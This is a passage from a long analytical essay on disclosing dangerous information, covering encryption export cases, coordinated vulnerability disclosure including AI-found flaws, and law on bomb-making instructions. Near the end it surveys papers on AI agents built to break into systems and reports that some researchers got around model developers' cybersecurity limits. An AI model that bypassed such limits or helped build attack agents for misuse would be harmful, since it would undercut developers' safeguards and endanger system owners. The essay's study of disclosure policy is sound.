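On 30 September 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and their order withdrew Fletcher's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place (*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, 2003). The government loosened its rules in January 2000, the case went back to Patel, and Bernstein renewed his challenge in 2002. A Justice Department lawyer then assured Patel that officials did not want an e-mail every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such promises to dismiss the suit in October 2003, without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Bernstein quotes her as saying that he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

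The case didn't settle the law, because a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts and a withdrawn appeal opinion is not a precedent. People often say that it did. EFF has described the case as a landmark that established code as speech, without mentioning the withdrawal. MTSU's encyclopedia entry, *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*, calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment.

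The better authority is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under the export rules. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but he might need a licence for the electronic version. A district judge held that the First Amendment did not protect such code. The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It left the export rules in place and sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new version of them.

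### Is code a device?

The government's argument started from the fact that a computer can encrypt with encryption source code once someone compiles it. The U.S. Department of State's *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* emphasized Karn's admission that his disk was a few steps from a working program. Fletcher answered that no computer can use source code directly, and that programmers also write it for people to read. The government was nearer the truth on this point, at least about Karn's disk. If compiling takes a few keystrokes, there is very little difference between having the source code and having a working program. Snuffle was a bad example for the government because its main part was missing.

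The next premise was that people mostly want encryption code for what it does. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented in the Ninth Circuit, wrote that the great majority of people have no interest in discussing the code and simply want to keep their messages private. Bernstein had submitted testimony from cryptographers that they publish in code because it is precise and colleagues can compile and attack it. The government offered no evidence in reply. Nelson was probably right about the public and Fletcher about the cryptographers, but the rule applied to both groups, and the cryptographers were the ones with something to publish.

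Officials also maintained that they were regulating the function of code, not the ideas in it. Nelson cited the exemption for print as proof. The exemption is fair evidence, but officials had also demanded a licence for Bernstein's English instructions, which translated his program line by line into prose that no computer of the time could run.

From these premises the government concluded that requiring a licence for source code is like requiring one for any other equipment, so the law of prior restraint does not apply. This is the weakest step in its argument. Fletcher objected that "one drop" of function would then cancel all protection, and that once computers obeyed spoken commands, officials could require a licence to talk. The government might have replied that it meant only code whose *main* use is functional, but then judges would have to decide what each program is mainly for, which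 depends on its readers.

The Sixth Circuit treated code's function more sensibly. It held that code keeps its First Amendment protection even though it performs a function, but that courts should consider that function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating the code. Officials must then show that the harms they fear are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will actually reduce them.

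On that view, whether code counts as speech matters less than either side hoped. Judge Richey assumed that code was speech but still upheld the export controls, because he would not examine the evidence of harm. Judge Patel held that code is speech but added that this did not exempt encryption from all regulation. When something is speech, the government must give better reasons for restricting it and follow a fairer procedure, which it can sometimes do.

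Under a separate provision of the 1996 rules, an American needed a licence to train or otherwise assist foreigners if he intended to help them develop, abroad, the kind of encryption that the rules controlled at home. That provision depended on whom he was helping and why, so it is much closer to the ordinary judgement about the chemist than a rule about what anyone may post is.

### Why the rules changed

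Under the January 2000 rules, people could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government and supplied a copy or a web address. Companies could sell mass-market products of any strength to most foreign customers after a single review. Some requirements remained, so Bernstein went back to court.

EFF credits Bernstein's lawsuit with loosening the export rules. The timing fits, since the White House announced the change in September 1999, four months after Fletcher's opinion. The new rules were also especially generous to source code, the subject of the case. Loosening the rules spared the government the risk of losing again before a larger panel or the Supreme Court.

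The other explanation is commercial: American software companies wanted to sell encryption abroad and complained that they could not. According to FindLaw, their pressure led to the transfer to the Commerce Department. Clinton ordered the transfer in November 1996, before any court had struck down a licensing rule. The 2000 rules also freed finished products, whereas Fletcher's reasoning about speech had covered only source code. She upheld a broader order by Patel that extended to encryption products only because the court could not rewrite the rules line by line. Trade therefore probably explains more of the change than the litigation, though Bernstein's suit may well have shaped the terms for source code.

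Officials have continued to use export law when they have no other power over unclassified work. The Dutch government later demanded an export licence for a flu paper, and the US government turned to export controls for AI models in 2026.

### What officials feared

The NSA gave three main reasons for wanting less publication. Foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or learn that their existing codes were weak and replace them. Published research might also expose flaws in American codes, some of which ran on equipment dating from soon after the Second World War. A State Department official added that terrorists and drug smugglers would hide their messages.

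These worries were serious, since American codebreakers had helped win the Battle of Midway, and in 1972 the NSA read the Soviet Union's confidential positions during arms talks. But the harm was lost surveillance, which could lead to deaths indirectly if officials missed a warning, whereas nobody could use a cipher to kill a city's population. In Bernstein's appeal, the government did not argue that publication would put the country in the direct and immediate danger that the Pentagon Papers justices had required.

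The availability of encryption abroad further weakened the government's case. Clinton's order asserted that exports could do harm even where foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere. Richey agreed that without controls, foreign intelligence services would at least have more products to choose from. That is true but nearly irrelevant, since an intelligence service needs only one good cipher. A stronger argument is that most people, including most criminals, use whatever encryption comes with their computer, so slowing the spread of built-in encryption keeps a lot of traffic readable. That argument supports controlling popular products, but it gives little reason to stop a professor from publishing four pages of code.

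Cryptography also differs from nuclear weapons in that using the ideas requires no scarce material such as plutonium. The National Academies point out that a cryptographer can work with pencil and paper. Secrecy would therefore have protected more in cryptography than in nuclear weapons, if it had worked. For the same reason, it was hopeless to expect that only Americans would have the ideas.

Officials knew early that encryption had great defensive value. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with business data, that strong encryption was one defence, and that too much secrecy could therefore damage national security. According to Pierce, the Federal Reserve's computers were moving $198 billion a day between banks by the early 1980s.

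Strong encryption spread, and it now protects most web traffic and many messaging services. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was still collecting communications on an enormous scale, in part by weakening or bypassing encryption. The FBI has complained for years that it cannot read some suspects' phones and messages even with a warrant, and some investigations have surely suffered. Outsiders cannot count the messages that the agencies failed to read, so the size of the loss is unknown. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, federal cybersecurity officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

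## Software flaws and publication after a delay

A researcher who finds a weakness in a new cipher can publish it and tell people to use a different cipher. A flaw in a program that millions of computers already run is harder to handle, because criminals can exploit it until the maker writes a repair (a patch) and users install it. Security researchers and software companies fought for years over how to handle such flaws and mostly settled on delayed publication, in which the finder tells the maker privately, waits, and then publishes.

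### Full disclosure

In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. The Defense Department then funded CERT, a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University that took reports of flaws and passed them to the software's makers. CERT generally published nothing until a patch existed, and some makers were slow to write one. Administrators complained that intruders were already trading information about the flaws. On Bugtraq, an e-mail list started in 1993, people posted full details of flaws, often with working attack code.

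Supporters called this "full disclosure". An administrator who knew about a flaw could switch off the vulnerable service without waiting for a patch, and could use the published code to check that a patch worked. Publicity also pressured companies that had ignored private warnings.

Companies answered that the posts enabled attacks by people who could never have found the flaws themselves. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed published attack instructions for that year's worms. One of them, Code Red, had infected about 359,000 computers in a single day in July, a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Companies were mostly asking for flaws to be kept quiet until a patch existed, but that had not been enough to stop Code Red, because many owners never installed the patch.

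Other companies turned to lawyers, relying on a 1998 law against breaking copy protection. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, had defeated several methods of marking digital music after an industry group invited the public to try. In April 2001 the recording industry warned him by letter that presenting the work could break the law, and he withdrew his paper from a conference. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened a small security group, SnoSoft, after one of its researchers posted attack code for the company's Tru64 operating system. Hewlett-Packard dropped the threat within days, and the recording industry said it had never meant to sue. Felten's paper came out four months late, although no court had ordered anyone to be silent.

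In October 2000, CERT changed its rule so that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the maker had a patch. Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days. This compromise is called coordinated disclosure. The fixed date is essential because it gives the maker time to fix the flaw but prevents it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

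### From discovery to publication

The AI company Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) and its glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), explain the ledger's stages.

Claude flags a possible memory error in August 2026. Anthropic writes up the finding and publishes a hash of the write-up, made with the kind of one-way function that Bernstein's program used. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once the write-up is public, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered it. The hash also protects the discoverer's credit, as the physicists of 1939 had hoped journals' submission dates would.

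An outside security firm then reproduces the error and judges whether it is real. On 1 September the library's maintainers, who are often volunteers, get a private report. The ledger now shows how serious the flaw is but does not name the library. Under the policy in force throughout 2026, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator on 1 October if nobody has replied, and the 90 days run out on 30 November. If the maintainers release a patch on 11 October, Anthropic holds back the full technical details for 45 days, until 25 November, to give users time to install it. The ledger names the library and the type of flaw once the disclosure window closes.

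Anthropic and Project Zero both shorten the timetable to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The timetable can also be longer, though Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in 12 years. They include Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors, which are far harder to change than software.

### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, began *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers say that loose lips sink ships.

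Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and rates each as high or low. Open-source programmers assume that attackers gain little and defenders a lot, so they publish. Armies assume the reverse, so they keep information secret. When both gain a lot, it may be sensible to share the information with selected defenders. When neither gains much, secrecy is hardly worth the effort.

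According to Swire, the value of keeping a defence secret depends on how well the defence stops a first attack (E), how many attacks follow (N), how much attackers learn from each (L), how freely they communicate (C), and how far defenders can alter the defence before the next attack (A). Secrecy loses value as N, L and C rise, while a high A lets defenders surprise the attacker again. A covered pit, for example, may stop the first intruder, but it is useless against the second if the first gets home and talks. L is low for a wiretap, since its target usually learns nothing, and Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) gives surveillance as Swire's example of secrecy helping a great deal.

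Master-keyed locks are a good comparison for software. In January 2003 the cryptographer Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Labs, warned owners that someone with the key to one lock could make the master key to the whole building. He wrote in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that the method took little skill and left no evidence, and that most such systems in offices, schools and apartment blocks were vulnerable.

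| Variable | Program with an update service | Master-keyed lock |
|---|---|---|
| First attack (E) | The secret protects until someone studies the program. | The secret protects until someone studies the lock. |
| Number of attacks (N) | Almost unlimited, on the attacker's own copy. | Fewer, because the attacker needs access to the building. |
| Learning (L) | High. | High. |
| Communication (C) | High, because attackers can exchange code anywhere. | High among locksmiths, unknown among burglars. |
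| Alteration (A) | High, because the maker can send a patch to every user. | Low, because each owner must replace hardware. |

The biggest difference is in the last row. If researchers publish a software flaw before there is a patch, attackers gain a lot and most users can do little. If they wait a few weeks for the patch, the same publication mainly helps defenders. Delay therefore moves the case from one of Swire's categories to another. For locks already in doors, waiting 90 days would have achieved almost nothing, because manufacturers could not repair them remotely. Blaze had to choose between publishing soon and keeping the secret indefinitely.

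Blaze had the better case for publishing. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), he described his attack as a rediscovery. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote to a security mailing list that the techniques were more than a century old and that every locksmith who took the trade association's course on master keys knew them. The secrecy mainly kept building owners from learning about the flaw. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Master Keys Vulnerable* pointed out that some types of lock were safe, so owners could act on the news, though slowly. Still, nobody knows how many burglars learned the method from Blaze, and a school that could not afford new locks may have been worse off.

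Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, rejected Swire's attempt to put physical and computer security in one model. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Aitel (2004) asked. "Do you know if I stole your chair today?" He was right that it matters whether a victim notices, and Swire's list has no variable for it. But Blaze's physical attack left no trace either, so whether a victim notices doesn't depend only on whether the attack is physical or digital.

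### Evidence on deadlines

Figures from Google suggest that deadlines work. According to Google (2015), makers had fixed 154 of the flaws Project Zero had reported by February 2015, 85% of them within 90 days. Makers met the deadline for 95% of the 73 flaws that were both reported and fixed since 1 October 2014. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because flaws reported after 1 October and fixed by February could not have taken much longer than 90 days, and the count leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Security Magazine reported that by the start of 2020 the share of all reports fixed in time was 97.7%. However, Google had no comparison group of makers without a deadline.

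*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly software makers patched flaws before and after disclosure. At any given moment, a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. The study is observational, and flaws that become public may differ from the rest in ways the records do not show. It also measures only how fast patches appear, and as Code Red had already shown, a patch protects only those who install it.

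Project Zero has adjusted its rule several times to deal with that gap. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for makers with a patch already scheduled. In 2021 it began to hold back technical details for 30 days after a timely patch, to give users time to install it (Willis, 2021). In 2025 it began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. These notices contain no technical details (Willis, 2025), but an attacker can learn from them where to look, which makes them a small attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whose cryptography book Karn had tried to export, had "mixed feelings" about the change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

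### GitHub and working attack code

Published attack code may leave an attacker with far less work than a description of the flaw does. In early March 2021 Microsoft patched several flaws in Exchange, its e-mail server, that attackers were already using on a large scale. About a week later a researcher posted working attack code on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share software. GitHub removed it within hours. Many researchers objected because a patch was available and GitHub hosted plenty of attack code for other companies' products.

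GitHub asked for comments that April and published a new rule in June. *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permits dual-use research, including attack code. It bans using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that do technical harm, such as by delivering malicious programs or controlling hijacked machines. If people are actively and widely abusing dual-use code, GitHub may put it behind a login, and may remove it only as a "last resort", as The Hacker News (2021) reported.

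GitHub judges code by how people are using it at the time, so the same code can be acceptable one month and restricted the next. Moderators could still have acted against the Exchange code under this rule because the attacks were widespread, but they would have had to consider requiring a login before removing it. The company says it assumes that people who post such material mean well.

The rule has left a lot of code in public view. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reviewed more than 20,000 public exploits and analyses in 2025 and another 17,800 by mid-August 2026. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the most common reason his team rejected GitHub entries was that they contained no attack code.

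### Whether repairs still arrive in time

Delaying publication works only if software makers fix the flaw before someone else finds it. By November 2026, AI had made flaws much easier to find, and fixes had not kept up.

CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, passed 100,000 entries for the year on 13 November by VulnCheck's count. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports another tally of 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

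Defenders can repair only the flaws they know about, so a long list of known flaws is not in itself a disaster. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% while the total has doubled, which means about twice as many flaws are exploited. Google's analysts, who use a much narrower count, also found an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. They attribute the rise mainly to attacks on flaws that software makers had already patched, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Attackers can use AI to do much of the work of comparing a program's old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack users who have not updated.

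In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the company's ledger of 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. On those numbers, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws sent to them.

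Anthropic's summary for the same day lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about one in eight. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared this count with VulnCheck's and found that Anthropic's includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while VulnCheck's includes only entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's count is the better measure of repairs. It is also an improvement on May, when Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic as having reported 1,596 flaws and seen 97 patched.

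One in eight is far below Project Zero's 97.7%, but the comparison is unfair to the maintainers. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found only about 2,300 flaws listed as reported or fixed, so roughly half of November's reports were probably still within their 90 days. Project Zero also dealt mostly with large companies and sent them far fewer reports.

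Much of the waiting happens before the 90 days begin. Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says it has confirmed more flaws than it has had the capacity to report. Maintainers can't repair unreported flaws from a hash alone, and other people may find them in the meantime. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Anthropic also counts 1,654 "duplicates", which its glossary defines as repeats of its own findings, so VulnCheck's November article is wrong to treat them as a sign that others are finding the flaws first.

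Some maintainers cannot cope with the reports they get. By VulnCheck's count, the developers of curl, a data transfer tool on a huge number of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities. Because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, they have returned to full disclosure for flaws of low and medium severity, and since 26 October have accepted reports of them only as public posts.

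### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero and Anthropic both changed their rules in mid-November. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish the details of each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed, and would cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed for users to install a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw almost immediately from its patch, so withholding the details afterwards gives "a false sense of secrecy".

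Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a publication deadline of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, for reports made from January 2027. The company says the old rules were based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and that this is no longer true. It also acknowledged that some serious flaws had already passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days, though a deadline puts little pressure on maintainers if the finder doesn't keep to it.

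The two policies treat severity differently. Silvanovich gives it no role, because attackers are no more likely to discover a serious flaw than a minor one. The damage that follows discovery also matters, but severity still does not clearly favour a shorter wait, because it increases the harm both from publishing without a patch and from leaving users uninformed.

Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden cut to the deadline would expose users to unpatched flaws. They also feared that they would have to fix the flaws Project Zero found before more serious ones, and that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they could not make. The gradual schedule responds to these objections, and its success depends on makers learning to repair flaws faster. AI may help, but *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found that two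 leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rarely produced a complete and correct patch for six difficult flaws. Newer models have since overtaken both.

Delaying publication probably still does some good for many flaws in large, well-staffed products. It helps small volunteer projects much less, and the researchers who set the deadlines have responded by publishing sooner. When a flaw is unlikely to stay secret, withholding it mostly keeps the information from defenders.

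### Papers on AI agents that attack

Coordinated disclosure fits less well when researchers build a general attack tool. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that presented AI agents built to probe and break into computer systems. Of these, 21 (39%) came with code, and another six (11%) included the prompts but not the full code. Only four (7%) explicitly cited security reasons for withholding the code or restricting access. The other 23 did not mention availability, so readers cannot tell whether caution was a factor.

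More than half of the papers acknowledged that criminals might use the work, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. Almost all described precautions for the experiment itself, such as confining the agent to a test network, but these do not prevent someone who downloads the code from misusing it.

The researchers had some reason to publish without delay. Only one paper reported a new flaw, and its researchers told the software's maker. The agents in the other papers mostly automated known attacks, so no maker had a new flaw to patch. Publishing the code also lets others check the results, and defenders can study it. But an agent that uses only known attacks can still help a criminal, because it saves the work of finding and combining them.

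The developer of the underlying model is the nearest equivalent to a software maker. Developers limit what their models will do in cybersecurity, and in nine of the papers the researchers got around such limits, but none reported telling the developer how. Happe and Cito want researchers to do so and to give the developer time to respond before they publish. That could work for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, where one change protects everyone. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot recall the copies, so waiting 90 days would help little, as it would have with Blaze's locks.

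## Instructions for violence, intent and the exception for mass killing

Delaying publication of a software flaw works because the maker can fix it in the meantime. No similar fix can protect people and buildings from a published bomb recipe, so American lawmakers and judges needed another way to decide which instructions to punish, and they relied mainly on the publisher's intent.

### The Justice Department's report

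The question reached Congress after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. A Justice Department official cited to the Senate a news article reporting that someone had posted a diagram of that type of bomb on the internet within hours of the attack. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California proposed making it a crime to distribute information on making explosives if the distributor "intends or knows" that someone will probably use the information in a crime. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution* that she saw "a difference between free speech and teaching someone how to kill". The Senate approved her amendment in 1995 and again in 1996. Negotiators from the two houses removed it both times, and the first time they ordered a study instead.

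The Department of Justice (1997) found that anyone who wanted such instructions could easily get them. It located at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress and more than 110 texts through a single website. Some came from underground presses, and others were manuals that government agencies and trade bodies had written for miners, road builders and farmers.

The evidence that these texts had caused crimes was weaker. Investigators had often found manuals in bombers' homes, and the department treated this as strong circumstantial evidence that the bombers had used them. But people who plan bombings tend to own books on the subject, and owning them does not show that the bombers would have failed without them. The department had better evidence in two cases. Members of an Oklahoma group were following a printed recipe when the FBI arrested them. Nobody was proposing to ban *Reader's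 Digest*, but a suspect in a Kansas bombing admitted that he had built his device from its article about the murder of a federal judge.

Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information*, reprint the department's legal analysis. The analysis begins with *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for urging crime only if he means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. That rule would protect a manual's praise of bombing, but the department was worried about the instructions. The government generally may not punish people for publishing true information that they obtained lawfully, even if they can foresee that a reader will misuse it. But it can punish someone for helping a particular criminal, even if the crime is not imminent. For example, a person who teaches someone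 in October how to cheat on a tax return due in April can be guilty of aiding the fraud.

The department therefore recommended two offences. A person who gave bomb instructions to someone in particular would be guilty if he knew that the recipient meant to use them in a crime. A person who published them to everyone would be guilty only if his purpose was to help readers commit crimes. Feinstein's original wording could have made knowledge enough to convict even the publisher of a book, and the publisher of any widely read chemistry reference work probably knows that a few readers will misuse it. The department conceded that purpose might be very hard to prove when publisher and reader had never dealt with each other.

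### A murder manual

While the department was writing, the courts were considering a case in which the plaintiffs did not have to prove purpose. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people for money, one of them a quadriplegic child. The man who hired him was the ex-husband of one victim and the father of another. Perry had prepared by reading *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers published by Paladin Enterprises. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

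To get a ruling on the law before any trial of the facts, Paladin conceded that it had intended the book to help murderers, but argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The trial judge agreed. He found the book "morally repugnant" but thought it did not incite anyone, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in court.

The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed him in 1997. Judge Michael Luttig wrote in the opinion (reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*) that the instructions were so detailed that it was as if the instructor stood beside the murderer. A publisher who meant to help killers could not escape liability by selling to a wide audience. Otherwise, Luttig warned, someone could publish plans for poisoning a city's water supply, admit he wanted to help poisoners, and go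 free. He thought film-makers and reporters whose work criminals copy had nothing to fear, because they do not intend the crimes.

The ruling gives less support for punishing publishers than it seems to, because Paladin had conceded the point hardest to prove, that it intended to help murderers. The company later settled, so no jury decided whether it really had. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), doubts it. Paladin sold 13,000 copies, probably far more than the number of would-be contract killers who would use a manual, and Volokh thinks it was making money from people who like to fantasise. After the lawsuit took the book off the market, opponents of censorship put the text online, where Volokh found eight free copies with two searches.

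### Section 842(p)

Congress finally passed Feinstein's proposal in 1999, the year of the Columbine High School massacre. The law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), contains the two offences that the department had recommended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it covers teaching or distributing information on explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. The offender must either intend that someone use the information in a federal crime of violence, under paragraph (2)(A), or know that the particular person receiving it intends such a crime, under (2)(B). Neither offence depends on how many people might die, so advice on a pipe bomb can be as criminal as advice on a nuclear bomb.

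Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California, ran a website called Raise the Fist, where he made available a protest guide that included bomb-making instructions. News accounts differ on whether the site hosted the instructions or linked to them, and Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that Austin denied writing the guide. He pleaded guilty under (2)(A). In August 2003 a judge sentenced him to a year in prison, more than the prosecutor had recommended.

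Austin admitted wanting people to build and use bombs during demonstrations, according to HITB's *Anarchist Web Site Lands Man in Jail* (2003). But he also told the judge that he "wasn't really thinking" and would be devastated if anyone used the information to hurt people. He pleaded guilty, so there was no trial that might have settled which statement was true. *Muzzled Activist* (Chowkwanyun, 2004) reports that more than a year after his sentencing, he was still the only person sentenced under that paragraph.

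The government punished Austin for his intent, but the guide stayed online. David Touretzky, a computer scientist and registered Republican who had "nothing but contempt" for Austin's politics, reposted it so the public could judge the prosecution. His copy was legal because he had no wish to help bombers, even though it was exactly as useful to a bomber as Austin's.

Prosecutors have since used the law. In the press release *Marion County Man Sentenced for Distributing Bombmaking Instructions*, ATF, the federal agency that polices explosives, announced a 41-month sentence for a 21-year-old Texan who had pleaded guilty in November 2021.

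### Possession in Britain

British prosecutors have much less to prove. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person commits an offence by collecting or possessing information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors need not show that the person meant to use it or pass it on. The defendant can offer a reasonable excuse, which the prosecution must then disprove. Since 2019 the Act has expressly included journalism and academic research among the reasonable excuses. The maximum sentence is fifteen years.

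In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the offence does not cover everyday material such as a street map. It also heard the case of a mentally ill prisoner who had collected material on explosives because, he said, he wanted to provoke his guards, and ruled that this was not a reasonable excuse.

Downloading a bomb manual out of curiosity is not in itself a crime in the United States, but in Britain the reader might have to persuade a jury that curiosity is a good enough reason. The British rule avoids most of the guesswork about motives, but it makes ordinary readers explain themselves. It also has no casualty threshold, so British restrictions on information are not limited to preventing mass killing.

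### What Volokh would protect

Volokh's study covers any speech that makes crime easier. His examples include chemistry textbooks, detective novels, articles on security flaws and news stories that reveal a wiretap or name a witness. Most of this speech is dual-use, and its lawful value often lies in the same details that help criminals. Suppose a legislature wants a record of the marks each new gun leaves on its bullets, so that police can trace bullets to guns. An opponent who says that owners can easily alter the marks will convince few people unless he explains how, and the explanation may help a murderer.

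Volokh would protect the explanation. He accepts that protecting dual-use speech may mean losing "a few extra lives" on top of the roughly 17,000 Americans then killed in homicides each year, and he thinks the country must tolerate this to have the First Amendment. He allows three exceptions, all limited to speech that gives criminals substantial help.

One exception covers speech to a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely criminals. Volokh imagines a retired burglar who tells a friend how to open a particular safe while urging him to give up the job. The burglar does not want the theft to happen, but he knows what his friend wants the advice for, and Volokh thinks that knowledge is enough for the exception to apply. He is confident about this exception, which applies to minor crimes as well as murder.

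He is less sure about published information with virtually no lawful use, such as other people's social security numbers and computer passwords. Someone who wants to prove that a company has leaked social security numbers can print the first few digits of each, so a ban on printing them in full would deprive the public of almost nothing. But judges might gradually stretch "virtually no" lawful use to cover material that has some.

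His last exception is for speech that facilitates extraordinary harm, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. It would let the government suppress published information of real scientific or political value, so it needs the most argument. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Free-speech law already accepts some risk of death, including some risk of murder, for the sake of open debate.
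2. Judges developed that law for ordinary dangers. It may not be suited to dangers thousands of times greater, just as the Constitution lets the government suspend the right to challenge detention during a rebellion or invasion.
3. Some information, chiefly about nuclear and biological weapons, could substantially help someone kill on that scale, and a ban might keep it from him.
4. Judges will probably allow such bans whatever scholars advise, as Judge Warren did with the hydrogen bomb article, so they need a reason that does not also justify bans on less dangerous speech.
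5. A threshold of tens of thousands of deaths is such a reason, because everyone can see that these cases are far outside the normal range.

Volokh concludes that the government may forbid publication even by private researchers who have never signed a secrecy agreement. In the affected fields, only people with government permission could do research, and they could discuss it only with others who had clearance.

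Volokh sets the threshold this high because he expects that a lower one would gradually let bans spread to less serious crimes. If judges allow a ban on bomb recipes, legislators can argue that drugs kill people too. A judge who has accepted a ban on drug recipes will find it awkward to reject one on information that helps people break into banks or computers, and later one on information that helps with tax evasion or copyright infringement. To reject a ban at any step, the judge would have to tell elected officials that a crime they take seriously is not serious enough.

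The argument's third step is the most doubtful because it depends on a ban working, and Volokh himself argues that general knowledge is very hard to suppress once people can post it online. A ban is most likely to work when few people know the information and nobody has yet published it.

### Leaving probability out

An ordinary cost-benefit test multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. Suppose a paper on a virus creates a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills 50,000 people, and a bomb manual creates a one-in-ten chance of killing one person. The expected toll is 0.05 deaths from the paper and 0.1 from the manual, so the manual is twice as harmful by this test. Yet Volokh's exception could cover only the paper.

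Volokh answers that nobody can supply such figures. The chance that a given paper leads to a plague depends on who reads it and what they can do in a laboratory, and there are hardly any past cases to count. He therefore tentatively supports restricting speech that explains how to build nuclear or biological weapons, without asking a court to guess how likely anyone is to use it.

That is sensible for a working weapon design. It works much less well for ordinary science, because much research on infectious disease might conceivably help someone start an epidemic. The only remaining limit is that the speech must give substantial help, and to decide whether it does, a judge has to estimate how much closer it brings an attacker to a weapon he could actually make, which is partly a question about probability. Volokh himself considers this question for the *Progressive* article, and doubts that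 it seriously endangered national security, since countries able to build the bomb probably did not need the article.

### The case against intent

Congress and the Fourth Circuit both relied on intent, and many people agree with them on moral grounds. Volokh thinks intent is a poor test for anything published to the world.

Publishers of dangerous material seldom want readers to use it for crime. Some want money, some want to show voters that a law is futile, and some, like Touretzky, republish a text because the government has gone after it. They know that a few readers may misuse what they print, but they rarely intend it, so an intent test misses most of the material. Such a test would also have protected the hydrogen bomb article, whose author was not trying to arm anyone. Volokh expects that judges determined to stop such an article would treat knowledge of the danger as intent, and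 many honest publishers would then become liable.

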